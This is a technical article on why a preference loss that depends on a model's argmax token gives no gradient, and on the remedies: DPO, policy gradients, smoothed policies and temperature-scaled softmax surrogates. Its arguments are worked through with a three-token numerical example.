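# Softened Argmax Surrogates for Preference-Based Alignment Training

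## Why a preference loss on the most probable token gives no gradient

Preference-based alignment training adjusts a language model so that its answers come closer to what people prefer. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to build a loss, a number that falls as the model's responses improve by this standard. They reduce the loss by gradient descent, which uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each model parameter to shift that parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. When the loss depends on the model only through its most probable token, that derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined elsewhere. A softened argmax surrogate is a smooth function that replaces the hard choice of token, either in the whole computation or only in the pass that computes derivatives.

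### From logits to a preference loss

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the informal definition that most papers assume, in which a language model is a collection of probability distributions over the next symbol, one for each possible beginning of a text. These symbols are called tokens and are mostly words and pieces of words. The full set is the vocabulary, and one special symbol ends the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

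The network computes these distributions in two steps. Its last layer produces a raw score, or logit, z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Every probability is above zero and changes smoothly with every logit, so nothing up to this point blocks a gradient. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) gives the derivative of p_j as p_j(1 − p_j) with respect to its own logit and −p_j p_i with respect to another logit z_i.

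The obstruction comes at the next step, when a token is chosen. Greedy decoding takes the argmax, the token with the highest probability and therefore the highest logit. This choice can be written as a one-hot vector y, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. A network that reads the token first looks up its embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents it. If the embeddings are the rows of a matrix E, the lookup equals the product of y and E, because the zeros cancel every other row. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, write the greedy choice this way, as a sum over all word embeddings in which an indicator function keeps only the best-scoring word. This form is useful because a sum of embeddings has a derivative with respect to its weights, whereas a lookup by token number has no derivative with respect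 to the number.

In preference training the network that reads the tokens is often a reward model, which maps a prompt and a response to a single score s. Developers usually train it on human comparisons with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. The probability that one response beats another is σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The corresponding preference loss is

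L = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(other))

with the natural logarithm. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.693, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. While the reward model itself is in training, both responses are fixed texts and the scores are what changes. The case at issue here is the reverse one: the reward model stays fixed, the language model produces the response in the "chosen" slot, and the loss is supposed to teach the language model to produce a better one.

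Most such training adds a second term, the KL penalty, to discourage the trained model from moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The penalty is β Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j), where q_j is the reference model's probability for token j and β sets the penalty's weight. *CosyVoice 3* (2025), which describes a speech generator built on a language model, uses a KL term of this kind to keep the trained model near its reference while training it with a reward on its output tokens.

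### A vocabulary of three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens and a response is one token long. The competing response scores 0.5.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Reward score | Loss if this token is the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.574 | 0.2 | 0.854 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.9 | 0.513 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.078 | 0.1 | 0.913 |

The argmax picks A, so the loss is −log σ(0.2 − 0.5), about 0.854, although B would be a much better answer. Raising B's logit from 1.5 to 1.9 improves the model by increasing B's probability from 0.348 to 0.444, but the argmax is still A and the loss is still 0.854. Once B's logit passes 2.0, the argmax switches to B and the loss drops at once to −log σ(0.9 − 0.5), about 0.513. Raising B's logit further doesn't change the loss.

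At the starting logits, A leads B by 0.5, so any change that moves each logit by less than 0.25 leaves A on top and the loss unchanged. Because the loss is constant around that point, its gradient there is zero. The same holds wherever one token leads by any margin. The only exceptions are ties for first place, which have zero volume in the space of logits. At a tie between A and B, an arbitrarily small change in one logit can make the loss jump by 0.341, so no derivative exists. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states that argmax in general is piecewise constant, with derivatives that are zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties. The network's parameters affect the loss only through the logits, so they receive no gradient either.

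The loss can still be improved. Raising B's logit by 0.6 lowers it considerably, and a search that tried large changes would find this improvement. Gradient descent misses it because it uses only the local slope, which is zero. A larger batch of prompts does not help, because the loss averaged over a thousand prompts is a step function with many small steps, and its derivative between steps is an average of a thousand zeros.

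The chain rule shows more exactly where the gradient is lost. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) splits the gradient of any model with an intermediate discrete choice into two factors: the derivative of the downstream loss with respect to the choice, and the derivative of the choice with respect to the upstream parameters. In the three-token example, the first factor is nonzero. If the score is written as the sum of the three reward scores weighted by y, which is exact for one-hot vectors, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is σ(−0.3) − 1, or about −0.574 (its similarity to A's probability is a coincidence). The derivative with respect to y is therefore −0.574 times (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), or roughly (−0.115, −0.517, −0.057). B's entry is the largest in magnitude, so the gradient at the token choice still carries the information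 that B is the better token. But the second factor, the derivative of the argmax, is a matrix of zeros, so none of that information reaches the parameters.

The first factor exists only if the downstream network accepts weighted averages of tokens and is differentiable in them, a condition that Niculae and colleagues state explicitly. A neural reward model that reads embeddings meets this condition, but a compiler that runs generated code does not, because the average of two programs is not a program. *RRPO* (2025), on emotional speech synthesis, states the same two requirements for a gradient from reward to model: the generated tokens must be a differentiable function of the parameters, and the reward model must be differentiable. The zeros affect only the language model upstream of the choice. With the token fixed, the parameters of the downstream network still receive a correct gradient,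 so one can train a reward model on generated text without these difficulties.

The same problem arises wherever one network scores the discrete output of another. *Adversarial Transformer Language Models for Contextual Commonsense Inference* (2023) trains a generating language model against a scoring one, and identifies the argmax between them as the point where the gradient stops. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), the score is a judge model's probability that a response is safe, and the discrete tokens again keep the gradient of that score from reaching the parameters. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) explicitly writes the predicted speech token as an argmax and feeds it to a recogniser. The reward is the recogniser's log-probability of recovering the input text, and the method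 has to replace the argmax before it can train on that reward.

Goyal and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem in translation. Their model reads its own previous word when it predicts the next one. In their example, the reference is "The cat purrs" and the model produces "The dog barks". The error at the third word stems from the choice of "dog" at the second, but no gradient passes back through the argmax to that choice, so training raises the score of "purrs" after "dog" instead of correcting "dog". Their loss still has a gradient because the parameters also affect the prediction of the third word directly. A preference loss on a finished response has no gradient at all, because it depends on the parameters only through the chosen tokens.

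### What automatic differentiation returns

Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which records the operations of the forward pass and multiplies their known derivatives together, from the loss back to the parameters. Where an operation's true derivative is zero, the product is zero. The library does not evaluate nearby parameter values, so it cannot detect that a slightly larger change would have reduced the loss. In *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) list comparisons, indexing and sorting among the standard operations with this defect. They call such gradients uninformative because the gradients give no stable local direction that improves the objective.

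This failure can go unnoticed. PyTorch's argmax returns an integer with no gradient link to the logits, so backpropagating a loss that depends only on that integer raises an error. Adding a KL penalty removes the error, because the penalty depends on the probabilities directly. At the start of training, however, the model equals its reference, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. If something else moves the model later, the penalty only pulls it back toward the reference. The run finishes and logs a loss for every step, but the preference data have no effect. Checking the gradient of the preference term alone, before adding other terms, reveals the fault in a minute.

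### The index of the maximum and its value

The argmax is sometimes confused with the max, which is differentiable away from ties. The argmax returns the index of the largest entry, which identifies the token, while the max returns the entry itself. In the example, the max stays at 2.0 as B's logit rises from 1.5, then rises with B's logit once B overtakes A. The max is therefore continuous, with a kink at the crossing. Away from ties, its gradient is 1 for the largest logit and 0 for the others. *λ_S* (2020), a formal semantics for differentiable programs, states that the derivative of a maximum depends on which argument attains it.

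That gradient can't replace the missing one because it doesn't depend on the reward scores. It is (1, 0, 0) at the starting logits whatever the scores are, so minimising or maximising the top probability would make the model less or more confident in A whether or not A is a good answer. Code that uses the maximum probability in the loss will produce non-zero gradients in the language model, and a developer could mistake them for a sign that the preference signal is reaching the model.

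Maximisation alone does not make the gradient zero. *λ_S* also treats the argmax over a continuous interval, where the maximising point generally moves smoothly as the function changes and so has an informative derivative. The exception is a maximum at the end of the interval, which stays there under small changes and has derivative zero. Choosing the most probable token always behaves like this exception. The choice can be described as maximising the logits' weighted sum over all probability vectors. Niculae and colleagues point out that because this sum is linear, a corner of the set always attains the maximum. The corners are the one-hot vectors, and a small change in the logits leaves the maximum at the same corner. Adding a curved term to the objective moves the solution off the corner. One such term produces the softmax with a temperature, which a later section covers.

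### Greedy output and sampled output

So far the loss has concerned the greedy output, the one token at the top. Deployed language models often sample instead, drawing A 57% of the time, B 35% and C 8%. A developer may then care about the average loss over such draws, Σ_j p_j L_j, where L_j is the loss if token j comes out. In the example this average is 0.740. It is a different objective from the greedy loss, and it behaves differently as B's logit rises:

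| B's logit | Greedy token | Greedy loss | Average loss over samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A | 0.854 | 0.740 |
| 1.9 | A | 0.854 | 0.707 |
| 1.99 | A | 0.854 | 0.699 |
| 2.01 | B | 0.513 | 0.697 |
| 2.5 | B | 0.513 | 0.655 |

The average falls steadily. Its derivative with respect to logit j is p_j times the amount by which L_j exceeds the average, which at the start is about 0.066 for A, −0.079 for B and 0.013 for C. A descent step therefore raises B's logit and lowers the other two. Each draw is still a discrete token that blocks the gradient, but the average depends on the probabilities of the draws, which are smooth in the logits.

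With a KL penalty, training can raise the average reward and converge without changing the greedy output. If the objective is the average reward minus β times the penalty, each token's logit at the optimum is the reference logit plus the token's reward divided by β. With β = 2, the logits become 2.1, 1.95 and 0.05. The average reward rises from 0.436 to 0.496, but greedy decoding still returns A. It returns B only if β is below 1.4. A team that trains on the sampled objective and then deploys the model with greedy decoding may therefore find that some outputs have not changed.

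Papers sometimes conflate approximating the greedy output with approximating a sampled one. The speech-synthesis work on differentiable rewards defines its token by a deterministic argmax, then replaces the argmax with a Gumbel-softmax, which imitates a random draw. This supplies a gradient but also changes the objective from the greedy output to the sampled one. Goyal and colleagues instead build separate greedy and sampling variants, and note that their original motive, removing the jumps in the greedy loss, does not strictly apply to the sampling variant.

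A third quantity, the loss at the mean reward score, is easily mistaken for the sampled average of the losses. Here the mean score is 0.436 and the loss at that score is 0.726, while the average of the losses is 0.740. Niculae and colleagues describe many smooth relaxations as moving the average inside the function in this way. This makes no difference if the function is linear, and it gives a lower bound if the function is convex, as the preference loss is in the score. A deep reward model is usually neither linear nor convex in its input embeddings, so with a real model the result can be higher or lower than the sampled average.

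Choosing the sampled average as the objective gives a usable gradient, which solves the problem when there are only three tokens. But the exact average requires a reward score for every possible output, and a vocabulary of 32,000 words, as in the translation model of Goyal and colleagues, allows about a billion two-word outputs. Training therefore has to estimate the gradient from a few responses, either by policy gradients, which weight the log-probability gradient of each sampled response by its reward, or by a smooth stand-in for the choice of token.

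## Checking whether the loss needs a gradient through the token choice

Many preference losses need neither a policy gradient nor a smooth stand-in for the argmax, because they do not depend on which token the model would pick. One can check a loss by treating every token in it as a constant and differentiating. If the preference still affects the gradient, ordinary backpropagation is enough. If the gradient of the preference term vanishes, the choice between a policy gradient and a smooth stand-in depends on whether the scorer is a network that accepts weighted averages of token embeddings.

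| Source of the preference signal | Gradient with the tokens held constant | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs of responses | Exact | Direct preference optimization, no surrogate |
| A stored response against the model's own greedy output | Exact until the greedy output changes | The same, no surrogate |
| A differentiable reward model that reads the output | Zero | A surrogate or a policy gradient |
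| A rule, a program or a person that judges the output | Zero | A policy gradient or stored pairs |

### Stored response pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on stored pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair holds a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt. If π is the trained model's probability of a whole response and π_ref is the reference model's, the loss is

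L = −log σ(u), with u = β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

This loss is the Bradley–Terry preference loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward score. The substitution comes from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert solves for the reward and gets β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

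The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. For token y_t at position t, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to logit j is 1[j = y_t] − p_{t,j}, where 1[j = y_t] equals 1 for the response's own token and 0 for every other. With w = σ(−u), each position of a response contributes the following to the gradient of the loss:

- chosen response: −βw (1[j = y_t] − p_{t,j})
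- rejected response: +βw (1[j = y_t] − p_{t,j})

The reference model is frozen, so it affects only the weight w. The tokens are labels that mark which logit gets the 1. They come from a file and don't depend on the parameters, so there is no argmax to differentiate.

If B is the chosen response and A the rejected one in the three-token example, with β = 1 and a reference model equal to the starting model, then u = 0, w = 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Both responses follow the same prompt, so their gradients apply to the same three logits and the probability terms cancel, leaving a gradient of 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0 for C. Raising B's logit from 1.5 to 1.8 lowers the loss to 0.554, although greedy decoding still returns A. The loss keeps falling smoothly as B's logit rises past A's.

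Lambert's implementation of the DPO loss takes four lines of code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer can compute the exact gradient of this loss instead of estimating it by sampling and scoring responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that the responses can come from any source, including another model. It also notes that lowering the DPO loss is not theoretically guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

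Other pairwise losses also hold the tokens constant. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) treats DPO, IPO, SLiC and REBEL as instances of one general loss on the log-probabilities of a stored pair. Replacing one with another changes the weight w. IPO, for example, squares the difference between the log-ratio margin (u/β in the notation above) and a target of 1/(2β), so its weight reaches zero at a finite margin.

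DPO's weight never reaches zero, so gradient descent can keep widening the margin indefinitely. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects this growth to confident factual errors. In its multi-epoch tests on Mistral-7B, bounding the margin reduced errors made with at least 95% confidence by up to 35.3% relative to standard DPO. Lambert warns that because the loss depends only on the margin, the chosen response can also lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses it faster.

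Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace part of this imbalance to the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability, which is βw/π(y_l) and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For a one-token response, the derivative with respect to its logit includes an extra softmax factor of π(1 − π), so it equals βw(1 − π) and never exceeds β. The imbalance they observe in trained models is real, but it can arise without exploding logit gradients, and softening an argmax would not address it.

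DPO's more basic limit is that it learns only from stored responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that a good response outside the data keeps its probability unchanged after a DPO step. This must be an idealisation, because probabilities have to sum to 1. In the three-token example, C's logit gets no gradient, but a step that moves A's logit to 1.9 and B's to 1.6 still raises C's probability from 0.078 to 0.079. The practical point still holds, because any such change does not depend on whether C is a good answer.

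### The model's own greedy output as the rejected response

Preference data can reflect the model's current behaviour by pairing a stored chosen response with the model's current greedy output as the rejected response. The rejected tokens then depend on the parameters through an argmax. Treating those tokens as constants still gives the exact DPO gradient, because a small enough change in the parameters doesn't change the greedy output.

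The difficulty arises when the greedy output switches from token a to token b. At the switch the trained model gives both tokens the same probability, so that part of u is continuous. The reference model generally gives them different probabilities, and u changes at once by β log(π_ref(b)/π_ref(a)). Suppose that annotators preferred C in the three-token example, again with β = 1. DPO lowers A's logit and raises C's by the same amount, while B's stays at 1.5:

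| A's logit | C's logit | Greedy token, used as rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.00 | A | 0.693 |
| 1.60 | 0.40 | A | 0.371 |
| 1.51 | 0.49 | A | 0.319 |
| 1.49 | 0.51 | B | 0.470 |

The loss rises by about 0.15 even though every step moved in the right direction. The next step pushes B down, A becomes the greedy token again, and the loss falls back to about 0.30. Training still makes progress, but the logged loss zigzags. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the jump at the switch is about 0.024.

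A surrogate gradient through this argmax would be worse than useless. The loss favors switching the greedy token only if the new token has a higher π_ref, so the gradient would push the greedy output toward tokens that already have high probability under the reference model, without adding any information about what annotators preferred.

If training succeeds and the greedy output becomes identical to the chosen response, u is 0, the loss returns to 0.693 and the gradient vanishes, so the code should drop such pairs. In a long response, a token switch at one position changes the tokens that follow it, so the trained model's probability of the whole response jumps too. Removing the reference model from the loss therefore prevents the jump only for one-token responses.

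No published loss appears to use the trained model's current argmax in this way. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) comes closest, with a penalty on the frozen reference model's greedy response. Sun generates that response once and caches it, so it stays the same throughout training. The penalty applies only while the trained model gives the rejected response a higher likelihood than the chosen one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of responses, Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.35% with the penalty, against 44.01% for the best baseline and 41.84% for DPO. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because Sun ranked the hyperparameter settings by the same benchmark score. The form of the penalty also matters, since a token-level variant reached only 41.36%, slightly below plain DPO.

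Developers more often sample from the current model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how online DPO does this: generate several responses per prompt, score them with a reward model, pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, apply the DPO loss and repeat. Each step treats the sampled tokens as constants, so the computed gradient of the average loss omits the parameters' effect on which pairs are sampled. The omission is sensible, because including that effect would favour pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin, whether or not their responses are good.

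Sampling the rejected response has a different effect from taking the argmax. Pan and colleagues study a simplified version with fixed chosen responses and rejected ones drawn from the current model, and show that it essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. At the start of training, when w is 0.5 for every pair, the rejected response's contribution averages to zero because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. With B chosen, the average loss gradient is (0.287, −0.326, 0.039) for A, B and C, exactly half the fine-tuning gradient. Rejecting the argmax instead gives (0.5, −0.5, 0), which pushes down only A.

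### Softening the policy instead of the token

DPO needs a probability for each response, and a language model's softmax supplies one even if users only see its greedy output. A deterministic generator has no such probability. Kim, Choi and Han (2026), in *D2PO*, encountered this problem with diffusion samplers, which turn random noise into an image over a series of denoising steps. They freeze the image model and train only the timing of the steps and the strength of the prompt's guidance at each step. Once the initial noise is fixed, the sampler returns one image, x_φ, so the distribution over images is a single point. Any other image then has no usable log-probability, which makes the DPO loss ill-posed.

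Their remedy replaces the point with a smooth distribution around it:

π(x) = exp(−α d(x, x_φ)) / Z

Here d is a distance between images, α sets how tightly the distribution concentrates on the sampler's output, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z would require a sum over all images, but two candidates with the same prompt and noise have the same Z, so it cancels from the log-ratio. The DPO margin becomes a combination of four distances. The loss falls as the sampler's output moves closer to the winning image and away from the losing one, relative to a reference sampler.

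Kim and colleagues compare this smoothing with the Gumbel-softmax, and α resembles an inverse temperature. But the smoothing applies to the policy, the distribution that DPO evaluates, and the output is still an ordinary image. A softened argmax, by contrast, changes the downstream network's input.

This training builds its image preference pairs without human judges. The winner comes from running the same sampler with twice as many steps. The loser is a degraded copy of the sampler's own output, for example after a low-pass filter, with gradients through the copy switched off. This closely resembles rejecting a model's own greedy response, but without the sudden switches, because an image can change continuously.

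The results on Stable Diffusion v1.5 are mixed. The table lists the FID for D2PO, followed by the FID for the best of three baselines. FID measures the distance between the distributions of generated and real images, so lower is better.

| Steps | iPNDM solver | UniPC solver | DPM-Solver++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.69 / 17.60 | 16.97 / 18.34 | 16.84 / 17.46 |
| 5 | 13.38 / 13.59 | 14.47 / 13.89 | 14.16 / 13.27 |
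| 6 | 13.54 / 12.33 | 14.38 / 12.38 | 14.00 / 12.41 |
| 7 | 12.71 / 11.89 | 13.61 / 12.12 | 13.52 / 12.09 |

D2PO also had the highest scores from two models of visual quality in all twelve settings. Kim and colleagues interpret the worse FID at six and seven steps as an expected side effect of optimising for perceptual quality. That is plausible, but they do not test it separately.

Their ablation is more informative about the smoothing itself. The full method measures distance by comparing the frozen network's noise predictions for the two images at many noise levels. Replacing this with a standard perceptual distance raised the four-step FID on the iPNDM solver from 15.69 to 17.88, slightly worse than the best baseline. The smooth distribution made it possible to use DPO, but the gain over earlier methods depended on a good distance measure.

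### A differentiable reward model that reads the output

A surrogate can help when a reward model scores the language model's own output because, as shown earlier, the argmax is the only reason the gradient is zero. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) keeps the derivative of the downstream function and replaces the derivative of the argmax with that of a softmax.

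A gradient through the token choice is attractive because one backward pass through the reward model gives a value for every token in the vocabulary at every position, including tokens that the language model did not produce. A sampling-based method can identify a good token only after drawing it, which takes a thousand draws on average for a token with probability 0.001.

The derivative at A correctly favoured B in the three-token example, where the score is linear in the token weights. A real reward model's score is not linear, so its derivative at A is only a local estimate of the effect of replacing A with B, and the estimate may be wrong. The approach also requires access to the reward model's weights and a way to match the two networks' vocabularies.

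A differentiable reward model makes a surrogate possible but not necessary. Policy gradients and online DPO can use the same reward model, and online DPO uses it only to rank complete responses. The surrogate provides more detailed feedback per response but introduces some bias. Whether the added detail outweighs the bias is an empirical question that a later section covers.

### A rule, a program or a human judge

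A softened argmax doesn't help when a test suite, an answer checker or a person judges the complete text, because the judge provides no gradient to pass back to the tokens. A developer could train a reward model to imitate the judge, which would make a softened argmax usable but add errors wherever the model imitates the judge badly. Two options remain if the developer trains on the judge's own verdicts.

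One is the policy gradient. Let r(y) be the reward of response y, and J the average reward over the model's samples:

J = Σ_y π(y) r(y)

The parameters affect only π, so ∇J = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇log π = ∇π/π, one can write ∇π as π ∇log π, which gives

∇J = Σ_y π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

This is an average over the model's own samples, so training can estimate it by drawing responses, multiplying each one's log-probability gradient by its reward, and taking the mean. The derivation never differentiates the reward r, so r can come from any judge, differentiable or not.

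Estimating the gradient from sampled tokens adds variance. In the three-token example, the true derivative of the average reward with respect to B's logit is 0.162. A single draw estimates it with a standard deviation of 0.311, and the estimate has the wrong sign whenever the draw is A or C, which happens 65% of the time. Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from the reward reduces this variance without adding bias, because the average of ∇log π is zero. With b equal to the mean reward of 0.436, the standard deviation drops to 0.103 and all three possible draws give the correct sign. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true derivative takes about 370 draws without the baseline and about 41 with it.

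Long responses are harder because a single reward covers every token. Suppose the reward is the sum of 100 independent scores, one per position, each distributed as in the example. The derivative for B's logit at one position is still 0.162, but the other 99 scores now add noise to its estimate. The standard deviation rises to about 1.6 even with the baseline, and reaching the same precision takes about 10,000 responses. Real training tolerates noisier steps than this and averages over many of them, but each sample still requires generating a full response. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) name high variance in these estimates as the main reason reinforcement learning is unstable in alignment.

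The other option is to turn the verdicts into stored pairs. *Q-Reflector* (2026) does this for a model that compares screenshots taken before and after an action and gives a verdict. It samples five responses per input at temperature 0.8 and sorts them by whether the verdict matches a checked label. It then applies standard DPO, which needs at least one correct and one incorrect response per input. The 880 training inputs yielded 559 pairs. An input yields no pair if all five verdicts are right or all five are wrong, so this method provides no signal on the hardest cases. The label also covers only the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

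DPO and online rejection sampling both multiply the log-probability gradient of fixed tokens by a weight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the two methods in a common notation and notes that in mathematics a rule can replace human preference. Online rejection sampling trains only on the correct responses, which amounts to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and an adjustment for length.

This extends to discrete choices other than tokens. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, train a small layer on a frozen Llama 3 model to choose the sampling temperature for each token or response. During training they sample the temperature, score the responses with a reward model or an answer checker, and apply a DPO-style loss to the temperatures behind the best and worst responses. The layer takes the argmax only at deployment, so training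 never has to differentiate it. One variant of their loss sums over all the temperature options at each token instead of using the sampled one. This is practical for a short list of temperatures, but there are far too many possible responses to sum over them the same way.

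## Replacing the argmax with a temperature-scaled softmax

When a differentiable reward model reads the language model's output, the argmax is the only step that blocks the gradient. The most direct remedy is to replace it with a softmax of the logits divided by a temperature τ, a positive number that sets how sharp the result is:

p_j = exp(z_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ)

At τ = 1, the softmax p is the model's own next-token distribution. Lowering τ increases the differences between the scaled logits, so the top token gets more of the probability. As τ approaches 0, p approaches the one-hot vector of the argmax, except that tokens tied for first place split the probability equally. As τ grows without limit, p approaches the uniform distribution. Some papers use the inverse temperature, 1/τ, for which larger values give a sharper distribution. This temperature affects only the training signal, and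 developers set the sampling temperature for deployment separately.

The argmax maximises the weighted sum Σ p_j z_j. Adding τ times the entropy, −Σ p_j log p_j, to this sum and maximising the total gives the same softmax formula. The entropy is largest when the weights are equal. At the new maximum, z_j − τ(log p_j + 1) is the same for every token, so p_j is proportional to exp(z_j/τ).

Temperatures that look mild with three tokens can be extreme with a real vocabulary, because thousands of improbable tokens each keep a little weight. Suppose one token's logit is 10 higher than those of 31,999 other tokens, which all have the same logit. Its weight is above 0.999 at τ = 0.5, about 0.41 at τ = 1 and below 0.005 at τ = 2.

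### What the reward model reads

The reward model's input is a soft embedding, Σ_j p_j E_j, the average of all the token embeddings weighted by p, because p does not identify a single token. If A, B and C from the three-token example had the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the soft embedding at τ = 1 would be (0.496, 0.271), which is not the embedding of any token. At τ = 0.1 it would be (0.993, 0.007), very close to A's embedding.

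The average has to use the reward model's embedding matrix, so index j must refer to the same token in the generator and the reward model. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) trains a language model on a sentiment reward through soft embeddings with added random noise. It meets this condition by giving the reward model the generator's architecture and vocabulary. To save memory, it computes the softmax over only the 256 highest logits out of about 32,000. The other tokens then get no gradient from the reward at that step, even if they would raise the reward.

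A reward model trained on ordinary text has never received an embedding that lies between tokens as input, and its scores for real tokens don't determine its score there. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true gradient depends only on the scores of one-hot vectors, while the surrogate gradient also depends on how the network behaves between them. For example, subtracting 3p_A p_B from the weighted score 0.2p_A + 0.9p_B + 0.1p_C leaves each token's score unchanged, because the extra term is zero whenever one token has all the weight. But at τ = 1 it changes the derivative with respect to B's logit from 0.162 to about −0.02, so training would lower the logit of the best token.

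Most of the evidence on how networks process such mixtures comes from soft thinking, in which a language model receives its own soft embeddings as input while it reasons. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) describes the usual method, which discards improbable tokens, which are unreliable, and rescales the remaining weights before averaging. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models given these mixtures rely mostly on the highest-probability token. *CoTS* (2026) warns that repeatedly feeding soft vectors to a frozen model can make its text unstable or repetitive. To limit this, it blends each soft vector with the embedding of a sampled token.

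Reward models may behave differently, but one that mostly ignores the second token in a mixture would still give a poor estimate of the value of switching to that token. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard that if a soft token represents uncertainty, the network's prediction for it should equal the average of its predictions for the individual tokens. To test a reward model against this standard, one can compare the score of a soft embedding with the weighted average of the scores of its main tokens at a few positions, which takes only a handful of forward passes.

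### How the gradient depends on the temperature

The derivatives of the tempered softmax form a matrix called the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of p_i with respect to z_j:

J = (diag(p) − ppᵀ)/τ

Here diag(p) has p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the entries of the Jacobian are the ordinary softmax derivatives given earlier, divided by τ. Each row sums to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves p unchanged.

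In the three-token example, B's row at τ = 1 is (−0.200, 0.227, −0.027). Multiplying these entries by the scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 and adding them up gives the derivative of the mean score s̄ = Σ p_j s_j with respect to B's logit, 0.162. For any temperature this works out to

∂s̄/∂z_B = p_B (s_B − s̄)/τ

A token's logit therefore rises if its score is above the current average. At τ = 1, the weights are the model's own probabilities, and the score in this example is linear, so the softmax derivative equals the true derivative of the average reward, which policy gradients estimate from samples. The preference loss multiplies this derivative by σ(s̄ − 0.5) − 1, about −0.516 at τ = 1, so a descent step on the loss raises B's logit.

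| τ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Mean score | Derivative for B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.363 | 0.171 | 0.437 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | 0.436 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.384 | 0.274 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.205 | 0.047 |

As τ decreases, the derivative rises and then falls sharply because the factor 1/τ grows while B's weight shrinks. From τ = 2 to τ = 0.5, 1/τ quadruples and B loses only about a quarter of its weight. From τ = 0.5 to τ = 0.1, 1/τ grows fivefold, but B's weight falls to a fortieth because it shrinks exponentially in 1/τ. The derivative peaks at about 0.313 near τ = 0.32 and falls to 0.0006 by τ = 0.05.

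When only two tokens are in contention and their logits differ by d, the derivative is largest at τ ≈ 0.65d. This peak is near 0.32 for a gap of 0.5 and near 3.2 for a gap of 5, but a temperature of 3.2 would spread most of the weight over the tail of a large vocabulary. No single temperature gives a strong gradient at positions with small gaps and at positions with large ones. If the model becomes more confident during training and its gaps widen, the peak moves to a higher temperature, while a fixed τ produces sharper and sharper distributions.

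Near ties have the opposite problem, since the derivative can become very large at low τ. If B's logit is 1.99 instead of 1.5, the derivative is 1.75 at τ = 0.1, about 37 times as large as before, and 13.8 at τ = 0.01. At τ = 1, the same change raises the derivative only from 0.162 to 0.177. For a confident choice, with A's logit 5 above B's and C left out, the derivative is about 0.005 at τ = 1 and roughly 10⁻²¹ at τ = 0.1.

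A graph of the mean score against B's logit shows both effects. At low temperatures, the curve rises from about 0.2 (A's score) to 0.9 (B's score), with around nine-tenths of the rise occurring while the two logits are within 3τ of each other. Lowering τ fits the same total rise of about 0.7 into a narrower range of logits, so the curve gets steeper near the tie and flatter everywhere else. As τ approaches zero, the curve approaches the argmax's sudden jump.

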